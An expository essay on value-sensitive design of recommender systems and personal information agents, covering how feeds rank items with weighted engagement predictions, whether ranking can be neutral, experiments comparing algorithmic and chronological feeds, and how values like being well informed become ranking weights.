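# Value-sensitive design of recommender systems and personal information agents

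## How recommenders choose items, and what value-sensitive design asks of them

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person from a larger stock, usually by predicting the person's response to each item. Such systems fill the feeds of social networks and video sites, and pick songs, news stories, job adverts and products in online shops. Unlike a search engine, a recommender can work without a query, which matters particularly for news because people can't search for an event they haven't heard of. The technique goes back to the collaborative filtering programs of the 1990s, which looked for patterns across users (people who liked this film also liked that one). Facebook's owner, Meta, reports that it now ranks a separate feed for each of the site's more than two billion users, most of whom have more posts waiting than they could look through in one session.

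In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues ask how recommender systems could serve the values of individuals and societies. They take the term "value" from value-sensitive design, where it means whatever a person or group considers important in life. Value-sensitive design is a method that brings the values of everyone a system affects into the technical work of building it.

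In the 2022 preprint of the same article, Stray and colleagues argue that a list of harms to avoid leaves a company's main question open. A rule against false news removes some stories, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining thousands should come first. Software that ranks items needs some measure of better and worse.

### From the stock to the screen

Stray and colleagues describe a simplified design that many commercial recommender systems share, though the details differ between companies. The system starts with a pool of items. A news organization may recommend only its own articles, a music service gets its items from publishers, and a social network accepts whatever its users post without reviewing it first. Moderators and automatic filters remove items that break the platform's rules before the system selects items for each user.

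Candidate selection comes next, when a user opens the app. A fast, fairly crude program cuts a stock of possibly billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit this user at this moment. It errs on the side of letting too much through, because later stages can discard poor candidates but cannot recover good ones it left out. For posts from a user's own connections, Facebook gathers everything recent from the user's friends, Groups and Pages. According to xAI, which publishes the code for the For You feed on X (formerly Twitter), that feed draws mainly on posts from accounts the user follows and posts that a retrieval model finds in the worldwide stock. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that X put this code online on January 20, 2026, so outsiders can follow the steps of at least one large feed.

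For each candidate, the system then predicts how the user will respond. Facebook uses thousands of inputs, which engineers call signals, such as how long the user spends looking at photos, how often she interacts with a given friend's posts, the time of day, and the phone's battery level. More than 100 prediction models turn these signals into estimates, such as the chance that she will comment on a post or share it. X relies on a transformer, the type of neural network used in large language models. xAI derived this transformer from its own language model, Grok.

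Most of these predictions concern engagement. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, define engagement as an action a user takes on an item, such as a click, a comment or time spent watching. Stray and colleagues add that the behaviour must be of a kind that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. This makes engagement a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the value that designers care about. Meta acknowledges that no single prediction is a perfect gauge of whether a post is valuable to a user.

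Some of Facebook's models predict how a user would answer a survey question about a particular item, such as whether a post was worth their time. Platforms show these item-level surveys to only a small fraction of users, so a model has to estimate how everyone else would have answered.

The system uses the predictions to compute a ranking score for each candidate, then sorts the candidates by score. The score rates each item separately, so the system compares the items with one another in a final adjustment, which engineers call re-ranking. For example, five posts from the same Group might all score well, but Facebook tries not to show them in a row. It then mixes in posts from accounts the user has no connection to and, finally, advertisements.

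The system then logs what the user does. ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter) Post* lists logging among the tasks at the end of X's pipeline, which starts the next visit by fetching the posts that the user recently liked, replied to and reposted. Engineers also retrain prediction models on logged responses, so the feed's past selections shape its later predictions. However, the log holds responses only to items that the system showed. Cunningham and colleagues warn that such data can mislead anyone studying how quality and engagement are related. Suppose a feed shows only posts that are good, catchy or both. Posts that are neither never reach the log, so quality and catchiness will seem negatively correlated among logged posts even if they are unrelated across all available posts.

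### The ranking score

In its simplest form the ranking score is a weighted sum of predictions:

score(u, i) = w₁ · p₁(u, i) + w₂ · p₂(u, i) + … + wₙ · pₙ(u, i)

Here p₁(u, i) is the predicted probability that user u responds to item i in a particular way, such as clicking, and the weight w₁ sets how much that response counts. The other terms do the same for comments, shares and any other responses the designers include. An invented example with two posts and three responses illustrates the formula.

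| Predicted response | Post A | Post B | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| Comment | 0.10 | 0.02 | 5 | 5 |
| User calls the post worth their time | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 | 2 |

Under the old weights, post A scores 0.30 × 1 + 0.10 × 5 = 0.80 and post B scores 0.20 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 0.30, so A comes first. The new weight on the survey answer adds 0.20 × 2 = 0.40 to A and 0.60 × 2 = 1.20 to B, so B comes first, with 1.50 to A's 1.20. The two scores are equal when 0.80 + 0.20w = 0.30 + 0.60w, where w is the survey weight, so the order flips at w = 1.25.

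The posts, the user and the predictions are the same in both cases, and only one weight has changed. With a weight of 1, A would still have ranked first, by 1.00 to 0.90, so a company could truthfully announce that its feed now takes account of what users find worthwhile and still show this user the same post first. A weight's size matters only relative to the other weights, since multiplying all of them by ten changes every score but not the order. Setting the comment weight to 5 means judging that one expected comment is worth five expected clicks. Comments contribute 0.50 of A's original score of 0.80, although the chance that this user comments on A is only one in ten.

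According to Cunningham and colleagues, the full formula in working systems often has hundreds of further terms, and weights can depend on context. In 2021, for example, Facebook stopped counting predicted comments and shares in the scores of political posts. Some terms, such as a rating of the source's credibility, do not depend on the individual user's response. Weights can also be negative, so that a high predicted chance of a complaint lowers a post's score. A chronological feed needs no such formula because it shows posts from followed accounts in order of time, newest first. Facebook offers one in a separate tab.

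### Four levels of objective

People often say that a platform "maximizes" engagement, watch time, or profit. Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a one-day workshop with staff from seven large platforms, point out that "maximizes" can mean four different things.

| Level | What it governs | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal ("topline objective") | Targets for a team or the whole company | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
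| Long holdout test ("holdback objective") | A team's results over 6 to 12 months; the test compares users who got the new features with users who did not | Change in views, in daily active users, in quality |
| Launch test ("launch objective") | Whether to release a feature, after an experiment of one or two weeks | Change in clicks, in views, in quality |
| Ranking formula ("value function objective") | The order of items for one user | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

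Daily active users is a measure of retention, or whether people keep coming back to a service. Retention is measured across users, so a single post has no retention figure. Engineers therefore put predicted clicks and comments into the formula and look for weights that they hope will eventually raise retention. Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how best to estimate these weights. A critic who says that a feed maximizes engagement and a manager who says that the company cares only about keeping users over the years may both be right, because the critic is describing the formula and the manager is describing the company's goal.

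Tests of different lengths can also disagree. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it considered "trashy". After three weeks people were watching 0.5% less, but after three months watch time had recovered and exceeded that of a holdout group. A launch test that measured only watch time would probably have counted against the change, even though the longer comparison favored it. The figures come from YouTube and cover one change on one platform, but they show why choosing the length of a test is also a decision about objectives.

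A value added at one level of a recommender can be weakened at another. In the example of the two posts, the designers gave "worth their time" a weight of 2 in the ranking formula. If the company still judges launch tests by clicks, the next team to adjust the formula has a reason to reduce that weight, and may do so without anyone deciding to give up the value. Stray and colleagues describe a common defence, in which product teams set numeric limits on how far later changes may lower a given measure.

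### Personal information agents

A personal information agent is software that finds, filters or acts on information on one person's behalf. Today its core is usually a large language model. A commuter might ask an agent to go through the morning's news and report only on the rail strike, or to compare insurance offers and fill in the form for the best one. A recommender serves an operator's whole audience from the operator's stock, while an agent serves one person, at least in name, and can draw on many sources. A feed shows the user a list, with lower-ranked items further down. An agent may return a single answer or a completed purchase, so that the user never sees the alternatives. An agent also doesn't need an explicit ranking score. Its standard for "the best offer" may lie in the model's training and the user's instructions, where it is harder to inspect than a table of weights.

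### Value-sensitive design

Batya Friedman of the University of Washington and her co-workers have developed value-sensitive design since the mid-1990s. Their case studies concern web browsers, office displays and simulations for city planners. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning) defines a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", with examples ranging from friendship and education to morning tea. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) narrows the definition somewhat by adding a focus on ethics and morality.

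The definition by itself is descriptive, so a designer can learn a group's values by finding out what its members care about. But the method also has a moral side that does not follow from the definition. Friedman and colleagues hold that facts about the world do not settle what ought to be done. In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman adds that values such as human dignity and justice have moral standing whether or not a particular group upholds them; slavery does not become acceptable because a group believes in it and practises it. On a news feed, what readers care about can conflict with these moral values. For example, the readers of a small town's feed may sincerely prize gossip that humiliates one local family, and a designer who considered only the readers' wishes would leave out the family's dignity.

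Value-sensitive design counts the family as stakeholders even if they don't use the feed, because the term covers anyone a system affects. Direct stakeholders, such as readers, people who post and advertisers, interact with the system or its output. Indirect stakeholders rarely or never use the system, but it still affects them. Friedman and colleagues give the example of computerized medical records, whose designers considered hospitals, insurers and doctors but gave too little weight to patients' privacy. Nearly everyone could count as an indirect stakeholder in a large feed, so the advice is to prioritize people it affects strongly and large groups it affects somewhat. Designers should also justify their omissions, according to the 2017 survey.

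In value-sensitive design, designers repeat and combine conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. Suppose the publisher of a regional news app wants its readers to be well informed about local affairs. In a conceptual investigation, the designers would work out who stands to gain or lose and what "well informed" means. Friedman and colleagues do this kind of analysis for informed consent, which they divide into disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. "Well informed" needs to be broken down in a similar way, because a reader who has scrolled past forty headlines about a local tax may not understand the proposal or have seen the case against it.

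An empirical investigation studies the people a system affects. It can use any social science method, and one question Friedman and colleagues propose is whether what people say differs from what they do. The publisher could ask readers which local matters they want to follow, test what they know a month later, and compare both with the log of what they opened. The log doesn't cover people outside the app, so somebody would have to interview a shopkeeper to learn that a false story had hurt her.

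A technical investigation studies the technology itself, either by examining existing mechanisms or by designing new ones. An engineer examining an existing mechanism might find that a weight of 5 on comments ranks quarrels about the council above reports of what the council decided. A new mechanism might be a predicted survey answer in the ranking score, or a rule in the final adjustment that keeps one topic from filling the screen. Turning a phrase like "well informed" into a quantity that software can predict is a large problem in itself.

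A study of browser cookies by Friedman and her colleagues shows why the investigations have to inform one another. Cookies are small files that websites use to recognize returning visitors. The team used its five criteria of informed consent to examine how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had changed between 1995 and 1999. Cookies had become more visible, but the browsers still accepted all of them by default without telling the user. The researchers then redesigned the Mozilla browser to show each cookie in a sidebar as it arrived. In user trials, they found that people who face too many requests for consent stop reading them and accept or decline by rote. The conceptual analysis had missed this, so the team added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. A news app that put a survey question under every story would probably have the same problem.

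None of this determines the weights in a ranking formula. Friedman and colleagues advise designers to treat a conflict between values as a constraint on possible designs, and to discuss it with stakeholders when one value directly hinders another. Stray and colleagues, who present their article as an exercise in value-sensitive design, call setting priorities among values a major open problem. They list about thirty values for recommender systems, from privacy and mental health to entertainment and environmental sustainability. The list draws on earlier compilations, including a large BBC user study, and on a workshop of roughly 40 people. Almost all the participants were based in the United States, and of the 29 who stated their background, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities. Stray and colleagues tried to correct for this by adding non-Western and feminist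 ethical traditions, but the list is still based more on input from experts than from users.

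## Whether a recommender can be neutral

If no method can tell designers how to weigh values against one another, they might want a recommender that takes no side. Technology companies often describe their products this way. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the US Congress in 2018 that Google's search engine delivers results "in a neutral way", while critics reply that no algorithm is neutral. The two sides may mean different things by "neutral", which has at least three meanings. A recommender could be value-free, meaning that no values enter into it. It could be neutral relative to its aim, meaning that nothing foreign to its job affects the results. Or it could be even-handed, meaning that it serves people with different ideas of a good life, such as a monk and a gambler, equally well.

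Nobody can build a value-free recommender, because ranking requires a standard of better and worse. Even a shuffled feed follows one, since giving each post the same chance favors frequent posters more than giving each author the same chance would. Using YouTube as their example, Rieder, Gordon and Sileno (2023) argue in *Mapping Value(s) in AI* that a recommender's norms come not only from its designers' intentions but also from engineering traditions, the way a company evaluates performance, and changes that emerge as people use the system. On that view, a team could remove every preference it was aware of and still rank some videos above others for reasons that somebody could dispute.

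### Phillips-Brown's argument about search engines

Neutrality relative to an aim is harder to dismiss. The philosopher Milo Phillips-Brown (2023), in *Algorithmic neutrality*, starts from ordinary cases. A tour guide's job is to show visitors the local sights, so a guide who keeps taking them to shops that pay him a commission isn't doing that job neutrally. Many photocopiers are built not to copy banknotes, so they aren't neutral either, though few people mind. Phillips-Brown concludes that a system is neutral only if its results are not influenced by external values, meaning values that are not part of its aim.

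He then applies this to search engines, whose aim, on the standard view, is to give relevant results. The companies that run them also want profit, but profit is not part of what makes something a search engine, just as funding is not part of what makes a scientist's work science. A neutral search engine would therefore rank pages by relevance alone.

Relevance has several dimensions. Suppose someone searches for "hurricane" and the engine finds two pages. One explains in detail how hurricanes form and discusses Hurricane Hortense, an unremarkable storm, along with forest fires. The other is short and covers Hurricane Katrina and tornadoes. The detailed page is more informative and contains more about what hurricanes are, while the short one covers a more salient storm and a more similar kind of disaster. Judging which page is more relevant overall requires weighing these dimensions against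 each other, and Phillips-Brown holds that no weighting is the correct one. If so, the pages are incomparable: neither is more relevant, and they aren't equally relevant either. The engine still has to put one first, so some value other than relevance must determine the order, and neutral search is impossible.

Some philosophers deny that having several dimensions makes things incomparable, though the argument requires only that it sometimes does. Another objection is that the searcher's purpose fixes the weights. A priest who asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks wanted to know about his motives and character, but Sutton answered that he did it because that was where the money was. Somebody planning a robbery who typed the same question into a search engine would want quite different pages from the priest. Phillips-Brown accepts that a purpose sometimes fixes the weights,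 but a child who is simply curious about hurricanes has no particular aspect in mind, so her purpose leaves them open.

He also rejects the idea of choosing at random. Suppose a newspaper can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws one of the six names, the interview is twice as likely to go to a Republican as to a Democrat. If it draws a party first, the parties have equal chances, but each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican only one in eight. A lottery therefore cannot treat both candidates and parties equally. This argument seems weaker than his others, because an editor who draws a name at random need not be acting on any value that favours the winner. The weakness matters little in practice, because engineers choose weights by testing them against the company's goals, which are external to relevance, rather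 than at random.

The conclusion applies only when relevance leaves the order of two pages open. Search engines must then supplement relevance with another value to settle the order, but they can still avoid letting other values override relevance. For example, pages about the basketball player LeBron James are more relevant on every dimension to a search for his name than Phillips-Brown's own website is. A search engine would override relevance if it ranked those pages below the website to serve some other value, but nothing forces it to do so.

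This distinction determines which charges of bias make sense. The European Union fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service over competitors, including the British comparison site Foundem. The charge was that Google had overridden relevance, and pointing out that every search engine is biased in some way would not have answered it. Every search engine supplements relevance with some outside value, so doing this is not in itself grounds for complaint, though the choice of value can be.

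Companies can also make a more modest promise, such as keeping political values out of the ranking. Phillips-Brown calls this local neutrality and considers it possible, but a company that achieves it may still be partly at fault. If engineers give salience a heavy weight, pages about a little-known party will rank low even though nobody intended to harm the party. The party has some grounds for complaint because relevance did not require that weight, though it would have none if its pages were less relevant under every weighting.

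### From search engines to feeds

Phillips-Brown extends the argument to recommenders, and he takes their aim to be showing people what interests them. In 2016 a Facebook manager described News Feed in those terms and said the company did not want to add its own point of view. In 2023 the US Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube recommending videos that supported the terrorist group ISIS. Justice Clarence Thomas asked how this differed from recommending videos about Uzbek pilaf to someone interested in pilaf. A recommender that treated both interests alike would be neutral relative to its aim, but it might also help a terrorist group find recruits. Phillips-Brown concludes that neutrality is neither good nor bad in itself.

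Interest also has several dimensions. In the earlier example, the user was more likely to click and comment on post A, but more likely to say post B was worth her time. The aim of showing her what interests her does not determine whether the survey answer should have a weight of 1, which ranks A first, or 2, which ranks B first.

The weighted sum makes the difference between overriding and supplementing fairly exact. If one post scores higher than another on every prediction, any set of positive weights ranks it higher, and ranking it lower takes some outside intervention. If each post leads on at least one prediction, the choice of weights determines which ranks higher. The more predictions a system uses, the less often one post leads on all of them. If the predictions were statistically independent, one of two random posts would lead on all of them a quarter of the time with three predictions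 and once in 512 with ten. Real predictions tend to rise and fall together, so this happens more often in practice. A post can also be better overall without leading on everything, for instance if it is far ahead on one measure and barely behind on another. But the weights still decide a large part of the order, and a feed has no query to narrow down what the user wants.

However, people broadly agree on what a search engine is for, but not on what a recommender is for. A publisher may want its news feed to inform readers, while a video site may want to entertain viewers. A term that rewards credible sources serves the aim of informing people, but it is an outside value if the aim is to interest them. In an earlier draft of his article, Phillips-Brown allowed that some search engines aim at credibility as well as relevance, and he argued that bias matters only as much as the aim it departs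 from. So nobody can support a charge that a feed has overridden its aim without first settling what the aim is, and for most large feeds that is disputed. An operator could also escape the charge by redescribing its aim to fit whatever the system does. Giving a feed both aims, to interest and to inform, doesn't solve the problem, because the aims alone don't determine how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

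A recommender that gives everyone what interests them can favor some ways of life over others, though it may look even-handed. It infers interest from responses, and some people's values lead them to respond more than others. A user who enjoys arguing comments all day. Another, who wants to read two good articles and put the phone away, responds very little, and the usual measures count a longer session as a success even if it isn't what she wanted. Phillips-Brown says in a note that an aim can advantage some groups or ways of life without anyone intending it.

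### The chronological feed

Critics of ranking often propose the chronological feed as the neutral alternative. It orders posts only by recency, which determines the whole order apart from ties. Such a feed can therefore be neutral relative to the aim of showing the latest posts from followed accounts, in the way that Phillips-Brown says a search engine cannot be.

Someone still has to choose that aim, and its effects are very uneven. If a user follows 50 accounts that post once a day and two that post 25 times a day, half of her chronological feed comes from those two accounts. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* similarly objects that a chronological feed doesn't penalize hyperactive attention seekers. It also points out that platforms built up their current stock of posts, from pages, groups and friends' comments, on the assumption that software would sort it.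 Accounts also gain an advantage by posting when their followers wake up. Even the platforms' own test versions are seldom purely chronological. Cunningham and colleagues report that they usually keep some quality filters and rules for variety.

Comparisons of the two kinds of feed therefore measure the difference between two sets of design choices, not how far an algorithm departs from neutrality.

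### Three sets of comparisons

The best-known comparison of algorithmic and chronological feeds took place during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. According to Cunningham and colleagues, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The participants were heavy users to begin with. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from the New York University research centre CSMaP, reports that those who kept the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time each day than the average US user, and those with the chronological feed still spent 37% more. Some of the time went to competitors, with Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*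 reporting increases of 36% on TikTok and 20% on YouTube.

On both Facebook and Instagram, users of the chronological feed saw more political posts than users of the algorithmic feed, and a larger share of posts from untrustworthy sources (70% larger on Facebook and 20% larger on Instagram). On Facebook, they also saw less incivility. Less of their Facebook feed came from like-minded sources (48.1%, against 53.7% in the algorithmic feed) and from sources on the other political side (18.7% against 20.7%), while more came from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences. Guess and colleagues nevertheless found no significant change in affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel toward their own political side than toward the other), political knowledge, or other key attitudes.

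Cunningham and colleagues point out that Facebook's algorithmic feed used quality terms as well as predictions of engagement. The chronological feed removed both, so the 70% increase in posts from untrustworthy sources doesn't show which of them had been limiting those posts, or that ranking by engagement protects people from bad sources. The increase was also from a small base. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), which draws on data from all active US adults on the two platforms, reports that the average user saw relatively little from such sources and that a minority of users saw most of it. In a separate experiment on consenting users, the researchers cut this content by about 70% and again found no measurable effect on attitudes.

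Twitter ran its comparison for much longer. When the company introduced personalized ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used this group to study tweets by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. They defined amplification as follows:

amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw any of the tweets ÷ share of chronological users who did) − 1

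A value of 0% means that both groups were equally likely to see a party's tweets, and 100% means that the ranked group was twice as likely. Every major party had a positive value, which may partly reflect heavier use, since people with ranked feeds look at more tweets. The differences between parties are more informative. In six of the seven countries, the ranked feed amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its counterpart on the left. In Canada the Conservatives had 167% and the Liberals 43%; in Britain the Conservatives had 176% and Labour 112%. In Germany the difference was not significant. Ranked feeds generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

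Huszár and colleagues could not say why this happened, and for individual politicians they found no significant link between party and amplification. They explain that the two results are compatible because politicians' audiences overlap to different degrees. They also warn that the control group saw tweets shared by users of the ranked feed, which probably makes the measured differences too small. Nothing in the data suggests that engineers wanted to help the right. The case resembles Phillips-Brown's little-known party, which suffers from a weighting that nobody chose for political reasons. But whether the left has the same ground for complaint depends on whether another weighting would have served users' interests equally well, which the experiment did not test. An amplification of 0% means that a party gets the exposure it would get if order depended on time and on who follows whom, which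 is not necessarily the fair amount.

The same Twitter group gives a second example of how the choice of measure matters. Bandy and Lazovich (2023), in *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, found that borderline abuse made up a slightly smaller share of what users saw on ranked feeds than on chronological ones, but that users of ranked feeds saw more of it in total. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, chronological users saw about 38% fewer tweets a day, and the rate of abuse in those tweets was about 8% higher, so they saw about a third less abuse overall (0.62 × 1.08 ≈ 0.67). Here too the ranked feed included quality terms.

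The most recent experiment helps explain why Guess and colleagues found no political effect. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 US users of X in the summer of 2023 to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% of them had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the team could study the effects of switching in either direction. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each feed for a smaller group.

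| Posts shown | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| With conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| With liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved somewhat to the right. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. The shift was small, at 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current news. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed affective polarization or party allegiance, although other researchers have since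 changed affective polarization on X by reranking hostile posts.

Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. Users who were new to the algorithmic feed started following conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in those feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. So when someone who has used the algorithm for years changes to a chronological feed, she still sees posts from accounts that the algorithm helped her choose. An experiment like the one in 2020, which only switched the algorithm off, could therefore miss effects that had already taken hold.

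The finding has some weak points. Only 1,206 participants had started on the chronological feed. They had chosen that setting, so they may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, such as a stronger wish for control. The effects seem to come mostly from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to confirm this. The results also concern one platform in one summer, under an owner whose preferences may have shaped its algorithm.

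### Public service media and the charge of steering

If a ranking has to rest on values, an operator could choose them openly and answer for them. Public service broadcasters, for example, have followed principles such as universality, diversity and independence for decades. A broadcaster that ranked its programmes by predicted clicks would be replacing those principles with a commercial aim. The master's thesis *To Nudge or To Remain Neutral* rejects commercial personalization in public media for this reason and because it limits users' autonomy. It recommends systems that build in public values such as diversity, subject to conditions on transparency, manipulation and governance. On Phillips-Brown's account, a broadcaster with this mandate wouldn't be adding an outside value by promoting diversity, because diversity is already part of its aim.

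The obvious objection is that this gives an institution permission to steer people. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann, whom Phillips-Brown quotes, considers it a serious intrusion on users' autonomy to tell them what they should see. Defenders can answer that the broadcaster only nudges. A supermarket that puts healthy cereal at eye level still sells the other kind, and a listener who prefers football to a documentary can still find the football. But a feed has many more items than a supermarket shelf, so those ranked low can be hard to find. When a change in 2006 moved Foundem from the top three places in Google's results to somewhere in the seventies, it was still listed, but its business never recovered from the loss of traffic.

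Every ranking steers listeners, so they cannot reasonably demand no steering at all, but they can still object to the particular direction. A broadcaster needs a much stronger justification for overriding a listener's wishes than for supplementing them. Suppose a listener would enjoy a documentary on housing and a celebrity interview about equally. A broadcaster that puts the documentary first supplements her wishes by using a public value to settle a choice they leave open. If she has said that she wants only football in the evening and the broadcaster gives her the documentary anyway, it overrides her wishes.

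A public broadcaster needs to be more careful with party politics, because it depends on the state for its mandate and often for its money. It could promise local neutrality towards parties while openly favouring diversity, but it would have to check whether its weights happen to help one party, as Twitter's did. Letting listeners turn the ranking off would answer part of the objection. Regulators have considered encouraging such options, but the experiment on X suggests that turning the ranking off does not undo all of its influence. A listener who switches to a plain list after a year will still have the subscriptions she picked up from the recommender.

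## From a named value to a number in the ranking

A publisher that wants its readers to be well informed has to turn that value into a number for every story before its software can rank them. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, covers much of this process with a values hierarchy of three levels. Values are the most general statements of what is desirable. Norms define what it means to respect a value in a given setting, and design requirements are what the product must do to meet the norms. One of his examples, which Delft Design for Values (2018) recounts, is housing for chickens. The value is animal welfare, a norm is that hens should have enough living space, and a requirement might be a minimum floor area per hen.

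Designers have to decide what a value means before they can specify it, a step Van de Poel calls conceptualization. If privacy in a health app means secrecy, for example, the app should collect as little data as possible. If it means control, the app can collect more but must let users decide who sees what, and change their minds later. If it means that data should go only where people consider it appropriate, such as to a doctor but not to an employer, the designers must find out what people expect and design the app to match.

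*How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from the European farming technology project IoF2020, states that the levels between a value and a requirement cannot be deduced from one another. A recommender adds two more steps that cannot be deduced, because someone must find a measurement for each requirement and then give that measurement a weight.

### Being well informed, step by step

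The publisher of the regional news app can start by deciding what "well informed" means. Stray and colleagues take it to mean that users see items that keep them informed about topics they care about or might care about. By that definition, a reader who cares only about football is well informed if she hears of every transfer. The publisher might instead mean that she knows enough to judge the council's plan for a new local tax. Suppose it chooses this civic meaning.

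It still needs a norm. Stray and colleagues describe a proposal to deliver a news item if the user has shown interest in the topic, if the events affect her life, or if she could help somebody. The civic meaning makes the last two conditions more important than the first but doesn't rank them against each other, so it doesn't settle whether the last space on the screen should go to a story about a tax that will cost her a little each year or one about a shelter that needs volunteers. Suppose the publisher settles on the norm that readers should learn of council proposals that affect them while they can still object.

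"Learn of" can become several requirements. The app could place a report on the proposal among a reader's top five stories at least once before the vote. This takes little work, but she may scroll past it. The app could instead show an explanation of the proposal next to the case against it, which would take the newsroom much more work. Either would be a reasonable attempt to meet the norm.

The software must then recognize suitable stories, and each source of data has its own bias. Reading time is available for every story, but Stray and colleagues point out that if older users read more slowly, reading time overstates their satisfaction. In surveys, people may give answers that make them look good. Editors can also rate the stories. At the Swedish public broadcaster, they score each one for importance, public service value and lifespan. But an editor's rating is the same for every reader,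 so the app can't use it to work out whose street the tax affects.

A news quiz, which Stray and colleagues give as an example indicator for this value, comes closer to what the publisher cares about. It tests a person after weeks of reading, though, so the publisher could use it to compare two versions of the app but not to rank tonight's stories.

Suppose a news recommender adds editors' ratings of importance, on a scale from 1 to 5, to the predicted probability of a click. A tax report has a rating of 5 and a 6% chance of a click, while a match report has a rating of 2 and a 24% chance. With w as the weight on the rating, the scores are 0.06 + 5w and 0.24 + 2w, so the tax report comes first only if w is above 0.06. At that weight, one point of importance counts as much as six additional clicks per hundred readers, and the ratings alone can't establish whether that is the right tradeoff.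 The formula also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, though the editors may not have meant that.

Two people who both want readers to be well informed can still disagree at every later step in turning that value into a ranking weight. Van de Poel distinguishes disputes about a value's relevance, importance, meaning and specification, because they may need different remedies. He also suggests reading the values hierarchy from the bottom up, by asking what each requirement is meant to serve. An engineer who inherits a weight of 0.06 can ask the same question, and may find that the weight serves something other than the value named in the company's announcements.

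### The catalogue of values and its measures

The publisher could start from a list of 31 values by Stray and colleagues. Each entry has an interpretation, example indicators and, where they knew of one, an example design. They drew on the BBC study, a survey of policy documents on AI ethics, a collection of well-being metrics and an engineering standard for ethical design. They added some entries by hand to cover known controversies such as polarization. The experts they consulted first picked a type of recommender and then rated how much each value mattered for it, since a value can matter more for a news app than for a music service.

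The example indicators differ in what they describe, which largely determines how a recommender can use them.

| Value | Example indicator | What the indicator describes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How common misinformation is among recommendations | Items |
| Tradition, history | Percentage of locally produced content | Items |
| Diversity | Metrics of variety within a list or feed | A list of items |
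| Control | Agreement with "I feel in control of my news feed" | A user |
| Well-being | Satisfaction with Life Scale, a questionnaire | A user |
| Civic engagement | Voter turnout | A population |
| Progress | UN Human Development Index | A country |

Indicators that describe items are the easiest to use in ranking, because a ranking score also describes items. A questionnaire about a user's life can show whether a change to the feed helped, but engineers can use it for ranking only if a model can predict how each item would affect the answers. Voter turnout is even harder to use, and a country's development index changes for so many reasons unrelated to the feed that it could hardly guide one. Stray and colleagues know of no design that would promote the value of progress.

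Even convenient measures can miss much of the value they are meant to measure. Diversity metrics usually compute how similar items are, so five articles on different topics may count as diverse although they share one political outlook. Stray and colleagues say that such metrics don't yet capture what social scientists mean by media diversity.

Convenience may also affect which values a team adopts. *Project HERMES*, from the Slovak research institute KInIT, describes asking several groups to rank the 31 values for a recommender and then working through a simplified version of Van de Poel's hierarchy. The developers favoured transparency, accuracy and explainability, which they could make measurable, while outside participants focused on well-being and effects on society. If the developers had chosen alone, they might have left out well-being and effects on society without anyone arguing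 against them.

### Values engineering

When a value has no ready measure, companies often build one from human judgement. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, call this practice values engineering. Designers notice a problem and name the concept behind it. People label examples, and a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) learns to predict the labels for new items. Engineers then use the predictions to change what the recommender shows, in the simplest case by adding them to the ranking score as another term, with a negative weight if the label marks a fault. A team can also track how common the concept is across the platform and favour launching changes that improve that figure.

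Clickbait was one of the earliest cases. Systems that ranked by predicted clicks favored attention-grabbing headlines, regardless of the article's content. Yahoo and Facebook responded by measuring how long readers stayed on a page before coming back, and Facebook also compared an article's clicks with its shares. These hand-designed measures missed a lot, so Facebook, Flipboard and others trained classifiers on examples people had labelled as clickbait. According to Stray and colleagues, recommenders with these classifiers work better than those with hand-designed measures alone, probably because they use more human feedback and a more flexible model.

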